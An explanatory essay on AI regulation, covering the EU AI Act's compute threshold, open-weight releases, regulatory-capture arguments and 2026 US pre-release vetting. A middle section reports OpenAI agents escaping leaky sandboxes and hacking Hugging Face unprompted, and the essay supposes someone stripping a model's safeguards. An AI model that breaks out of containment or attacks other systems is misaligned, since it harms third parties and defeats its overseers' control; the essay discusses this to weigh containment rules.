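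The final Act of 2024 kept both tiers and the 10^25 figure. It covers models as well as uses, so LeCun lost on the principle, but developers can release a model without a regulator's permission, so Tegmark did not get drug-style approval either. Under the Act's timetable, the duties on models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their makers since August 2026. The model rules took effect before most of the rules on high-risk uses, which are closer to what LeCun wants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules further.

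### What a compute threshold measures

A developer estimates the computation used to train a model by multiplying the speed of its computers by the time they spend on training. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days.

The computation threshold can be applied before training starts, because a developer already knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, while a test of danger requires a model that already exists.

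A compute threshold is still only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate over time in two ways. As hardware improves, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary activity. LeCun recalled that the PlayStation 2 exceeded an export limit on powerful computers when it came out in 2000. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* warns that a dangerous model might also eventually stay below the threshold, because better data and training methods let smaller models outperform larger ones. Raising the threshold helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

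The EU responded by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. LeCun was right to call any particular threshold arbitrary. This is a serious problem if models over the threshold are banned, but a much smaller one if their developers must run tests and report the results.

### Is publishing a model research or release?

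In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that an advance nobody has published isn't research, because researchers who keep their work secret can fool themselves, and others need to be able to check the work and improve on it. A rule against publishing weights would therefore restrict research as he understands it.

But weights are also a finished product. Someone who downloads them can run the model that day, without having to build it from a paper. At Davos the moderator, Ina Fried, said to LeCun that Meta's terms of use forbid dangerous uses, but "once it's out, it's out". He replied that Meta trained its models to avoid bad answers and had testers attack them before release, but admitted that this worked only up to a point. He didn't say what Meta could do about a danger it discovered afterwards.

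In 2023, Ng answered a similar worry by saying that governments could make companies shut down their servers if AI caused harm. This is a good reason to worry less about a model that runs only on its maker's computers, but more about one with open weights, since no government can switch off every copy.

In 2023, LeCun defended open weights by arguing that they added little danger. He wrote that a language model might save a would-be bioweapon maker some time compared with a search engine, but that person would still need to do the hard laboratory work. He also argued that if AI became good at finding security flaws, defenders would use it to fix them. Both claims may have been right about that year's models, but they depend on what a particular model can do, so a developer would have to check them again for each new model, preferably before publishing it.

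LeCun accepts some limits. He told the Senate that not every model can or should be open. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that the standards for publishing work close to deployment could be made stricter for safety or geopolitical reasons, though this would slow progress. He didn't say on either occasion who should set those limits, whereas Tegmark would have a licensing authority do it.

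### Harm before anything is on sale

A developer can also cause harm with a model it isn't selling. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. OpenAI disclosed other incidents too. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised in October to disclose more, and said none were as severe as those already public.

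It is unclear which of these systems OpenAI had already released, but the rules would have left a gap either way. A rule that applied only at release would not yet have covered an unreleased model. If a model had been released, the regulator would have approved it for customers, but would not necessarily have looked at how OpenAI ran large groups of agents on its own computers. A rule on applications would not have helped either, because nobody was selling a hacking service.

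LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them. They were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments that keep a program away from other systems, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

LeCun's diagnosis may well be correct, but it undermines his case for leaving research alone. According to Fortune (2023), he said in June of that year that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents unlimited power, so the prediction has not strictly failed, but it depended on the sandboxes holding. In October 2023 he complained that regulating research implied that researchers were incompetent or reckless,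 yet three years later he called many of them incompetent at security. If he is right, a safety standard for sandboxes would address the cause directly, and that standard would regulate research and development.

Supporters of the pause letter often cited the precedent of a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on containment measures for some DNA experiments. Ng thought those measures had been a good idea, because a pathogen could escape from a laboratory. He rejected the comparison because he saw no realistic risk of AI escaping. He was thinking of a machine that could outwit billions of people. The agents that escaped in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems were far less capable than that, but the incident is enough to make containment rules worth discussing.

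David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, has resigned and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Such rules would govern how a lab operates, even if it never sells anything.

LeCun could reply that ordinary law is enough. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, and a court can decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. Liability gives companies a reason to build better sandboxes, as long as someone notices the damage and the company responsible can afford to pay for it.

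### One model in four steps

Suppose a company trains a frontier model with 3 × 10^25 operations, uses it internally to write code, and then publishes the weights. Another firm downloads them and builds a product that recommends drug doses to hospital doctors. The table compares Tegmark's 2023 licensing proposal with a system that regulates only applications.

| Step | Pre-approval | Application rules only | Who is answerable |
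|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Auditors check safety and security procedures before the run starts | No requirement | The developer |
| Internal use | Permission needed only if the law counts internal use as deployment | No requirement, unless the use itself is a regulated one | The developer, under ordinary law if the model damages others |
| Publishing the weights | The developer needs a licence, which may forbid publication | No requirement | The developer for publishing; whoever alters or misuses a copy for what follows |
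| Medical product | The model already has a licence; major changes may need a new review | A medical regulator reviews evidence that the product is safe and works | Mainly the firm that makes the product |

The last step causes the least disagreement. A medical regulator can test the product on real cases to see whether it recommends the right doses, and keep it off the market if it fails. LeCun accepts this kind of review, which can take place before sale.

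If the product recommends doses that are too high for children, its maker can find the error by testing, and can add a check or withdraw the product. But if the cause lies in the training data, only the model's developer can explain it. The EU's rules for models help because they require the developer to document its work. The final Act exempts many open models from part of that documentation, but not those with systemic risk. The law would presume that this model has systemic risk because it was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations.

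Now suppose someone else downloads the same weights, trains away the safeguards and uses the model to attack the hospital's network. The maker of the medical product has done nothing wrong, and its regulator has no reason to be involved. The police can pursue the attacker if they can find them. Only the developer could have prevented this use of its model, and it had to do so before publishing the weights.

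Pre-approval would have prevented the attack only if the reviewers had discovered what the model could do and refused the licence. Even then, the attacker might have downloaded a similar model from a country with no such rule. LeCun made this objection in 2023, pointing to good open models appearing around the world and asking whether anyone believed regulating research could work. The strength of his objection depends on how far the best open model elsewhere lags behind the one under review. If the lag is a few months, refusing a licence mostly gives defenders that much time to repair their systems.

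## Would approval rules hand AI to a few large companies?

LeCun's charge of regulatory capture rests on an idea from economics. In his 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Governments can keep out new competitors, which established firms struggle to do themselves. Stigler thought firms often preferred this protection to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, though people now associate it with him.

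Almost any rule benefits some firm, so capture is easy to allege and hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss set a stricter standard in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that move. LeCun's charge of October 2023 could not have met this standard, because the United States had no licensing law to capture. But he accused the executives only of attempting capture, and their conduct since then is some evidence about whether they did.

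In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere campaigners and self-interested businesses can support the same rule, a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day, and they could leave the public argument to the Baptists.

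LeCun's charge follows this pattern, with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the bootleggers and Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists. Hinton's sincerity could not refute the charge, because the Baptists are sincere too. But the pattern doesn't show that a rule is bad, since the Baptists may have been right about alcohol. It also fits LeCun's own side. He seems to believe sincerely in openly released AI, and Meta, his employer at the time, had commercial reasons to support it.

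### What a review would cost

Approval can protect large companies even if nobody intends it to, because much of the cost is the same for every applicant. In an invented example, a review costs the developer $10 million in tests, paperwork and lawyers. That is 1 percent of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but 50 percent for one that spends $20 million. The larger company might welcome the expense if it kept the smaller one out of the market.

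Drug approval seems to favour large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large firms bear its costs far more easily than small innovators do. A rule can still make people safer while reducing competition, and Peltzman does not conclude that such rules are worthless.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules only for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company with the $20 million budget would pay nothing. Politics also doesn't always favour the biggest firms. Stigler found that when the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed,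 and the largest got 3.8 percent.

Exemptions go out of date quickly, though. Suppose a training run at the compute threshold costs $50 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. In six years the same run would cost about $6 million, and the threshold would cover many companies it once exempted. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests prevent this, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense. Developers would then have to test their models to find out whether the law covered them, so small firms would again bear some of the cost.

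Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from July 2025, gave annual revenue of about $100 million as an example threshold, and Anthropic has since raised the figure. The two proposals are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one concerned disclosure and the newer one adds outside testing. Still, a company trying to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to raise the threshold. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an essay critical of the newer plan, objects that it creates a "permissioned frontier". A startup can experiment freely below the threshold, but to compete at the top it needs the kind of safety apparatus that established companies already have. The $10 million fee would not stop such a company, since it is only 2 percent of $500 million in revenue, but delay or refusal might.

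Refusal of approval is also a bigger danger to open-weight AI than the cost of seeking it. Most small firms that use frontier models adapt weights they download from a developer that could afford the training. If a regulator forbade that developer to publish the weights, as Tegmark's 2023 licence would allow, the small firms could not get the model even if the law exempted them. LeCun is more persuasive on this point than on costs.

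### What the companies asked for

LeCun's best evidence came in May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Altman also said that new laws should not slow down small companies or open-source models, but a licence is the sort of barrier that Stigler expected established firms to want.

In 2024, AI companies took sides on a California bill, SB 1047, that would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, but they would not have needed approval to release it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic objected to an early version, but after legislators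 amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it. The bill's exemption for smaller models addressed the worry that regulation would favor large companies, but it was also one reason Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Capture theory predicts that most of the leading developers would fight SB 1047, so their opposition does not refute LeCun. A company looking for protection wants a rule that burdens its rivals, and SB 1047 would have burdened mainly the largest developers. OpenAI could have opposed it because it simply disliked regulation, or because it preferred a federal licence that it could help to design.

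Meta's opposition is easier to explain, because it published its models' weights and so risked liability for harm other people did with copies it no longer controlled. LeCun thought the bill would kill open-source AI, and Meta, his employer, stood to lose money if he was right. His argument may still be sound, but Meta's support is little evidence that it is.

OpenAI's later record doesn't fit the charge well. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI published its own plan for regulation in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a release. If Altman was seeking a licensing system in 2023, he later stopped.

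Hassabis's denial to CNBC is weak evidence, because an executive would deny the charge whether or not it was true. Google's opposition to SB 1047 is slightly better evidence, though the bill would not have shielded Google from small competitors.

Amodei comes closest to LeCun's description. In a June 2026 essay, he called for mandatory testing of frontier models for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for a government power to block dangerous releases. He also welcomed other companies' shift toward positions Anthropic had held for years. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*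 (2026).

Amodei's proposal would burden Anthropic too, and would give the government a power it could use against the company. But a rule that costs a company money can still help it by costing its rivals more. Because of the exemption, the plan would do little to protect Anthropic from competition by startups. It might do more to protect it from a large company that publishes its models' weights, since a cautious evaluator would probably hesitate longer to approve a model that nobody can withdraw after release.

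### Washington's approvals in 2026

The United States then built something like an approval system without passing a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would let such models reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute had already welcomed the idea in a statement by its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, who asked for a pre-release review "with real teeth" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026).

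The draft order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, and Görgen notes that it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The National Security Agency would have tested the models in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian agency whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

Trump postponed the order on 21 May, just before he was due to sign it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the voluntary system. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, phoned the president to object, fearing that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly phoned to object too. Musk denied influencing the decision and said Trump had spoken to him only afterwards.

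The episode fits the story of bootleggers and Baptists poorly. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before release. These campaigners wanted a much stronger rule than the two companies did, and Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly lobbied against regulation. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens the rules instead of using them to keep rivals out. Proving it here would require showing that the draft served the public and that the calls changed Trump's mind. The timing suggests the calls did, but much of the account comes from unnamed sources.

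Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the window from 90 days to 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies could let the government examine a model for 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order again disclaimed any licensing. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models.

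Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The controls concerned access by foreigners, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether, and they did not return until 1 July. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that export law is poorly suited to this purpose. In 2025 the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights as controlled goods. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after release. It says the real motive was probably the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

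The next company affected was OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article argues that although no single step created a licence, a company that had watched Anthropic lose its models could hardly treat a request as voluntary. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

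TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, called the controls on Anthropic medieval and compared them to banning the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He defended Anthropic even though he had accused its head of seeking regulatory capture. He also expected the ban to have little effect, and noted that many Chinese models were open. That is hard to reconcile with his fear that regulation will concentrate AI in a few hands. If people can download a Chinese model, they still have a choice when a rule stops American companies.

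### Who gained

The immediate losers were two of the companies LeCun had accused. Anthropic lost its best models for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for a full release. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. OpenAI may have picked up some of Anthropic's customers for two weeks, before its own model was held up as well.

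The organisations with early access also benefited. For Mythos, these included large technology and financial companies, which could repair their software before attackers had the model. A security agency might well choose the same companies, since so many people depend on their systems. But a small firm without contacts in Washington then waits longer for the best tools, which is a mild version of what LeCun fears.

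Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the measures could hand a victory to Chinese competitors. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 soon afterwards, on 17 July, and within three days had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. By then both American companies were selling their models again, so the restrictions probably explain little of the demand for Kimi K3.

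Uncertainty may be a larger burden than the cost of compliance. The administration reportedly finished its vetting framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, a legal analysis in Lawfare, Conner (2026) still could not say in October which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which he or his family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened. But secret rules favor companies with political access, and large companies usually have more of it. A published law with fixed criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that advantage, even if the costs of compliance remained.

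Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, raised a different problem in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Approval just before release will always be under pressure to move quickly, and it comes too late to prevent internal misuse or theft. She would have assessors regularly examine the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter. This would also make it harder for officials to hold up one company's launch, because no review would be tied to a launch date.

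### How close open models are

LeCun's fear assumes that open models matter, and by late 2026 they clearly do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each leading open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its benchmark score. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with a closed model released 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capabilities, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

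Both measures may overstate how well open models perform relative to closed ones. Raschka acknowledges that closed developers often have stronger unreleased models, and benchmark scores can miss weaknesses that appear in real work. Still, a lag of a few months is short enough for open models to compete for many customers. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark in 2025 and has since joined OpenAI, wrote in July that a world dominated by open weights could be "a dystopian hellscape". LeCun attributes the same attitude to closed companies, though disliking that prospect is not the same as lobbying for a ban.

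The small gap does not test LeCun's prediction, which depended on regulation killing open source. No government in the West has passed a law that would do so. The EU's AI Act requires no permission to release a model, and the American order is voluntary on paper. Open models have flourished without the rules he warned about, so their success is not evidence of whether licensing would have stopped them.

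Openness has not spread the ability to train frontier models very widely, either. Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, and Moonshot, though much smaller, still had to build an enormous model. Everyone else depends on a richer developer to train a model and give it away. A licensing law would therefore threaten open models mainly by discouraging the few developers who can train them from publishing them.

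Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent court rulings leave the US federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. An approval system might therefore restrict closed models more than open ones, the reverse of what LeCun fears. But if American developers still stopped releasing open weights, to avoid the expense or the legal risk, Americans who wanted them would depend on Chinese companies. The best Chinese model is already about three months ahead of Amazon's.
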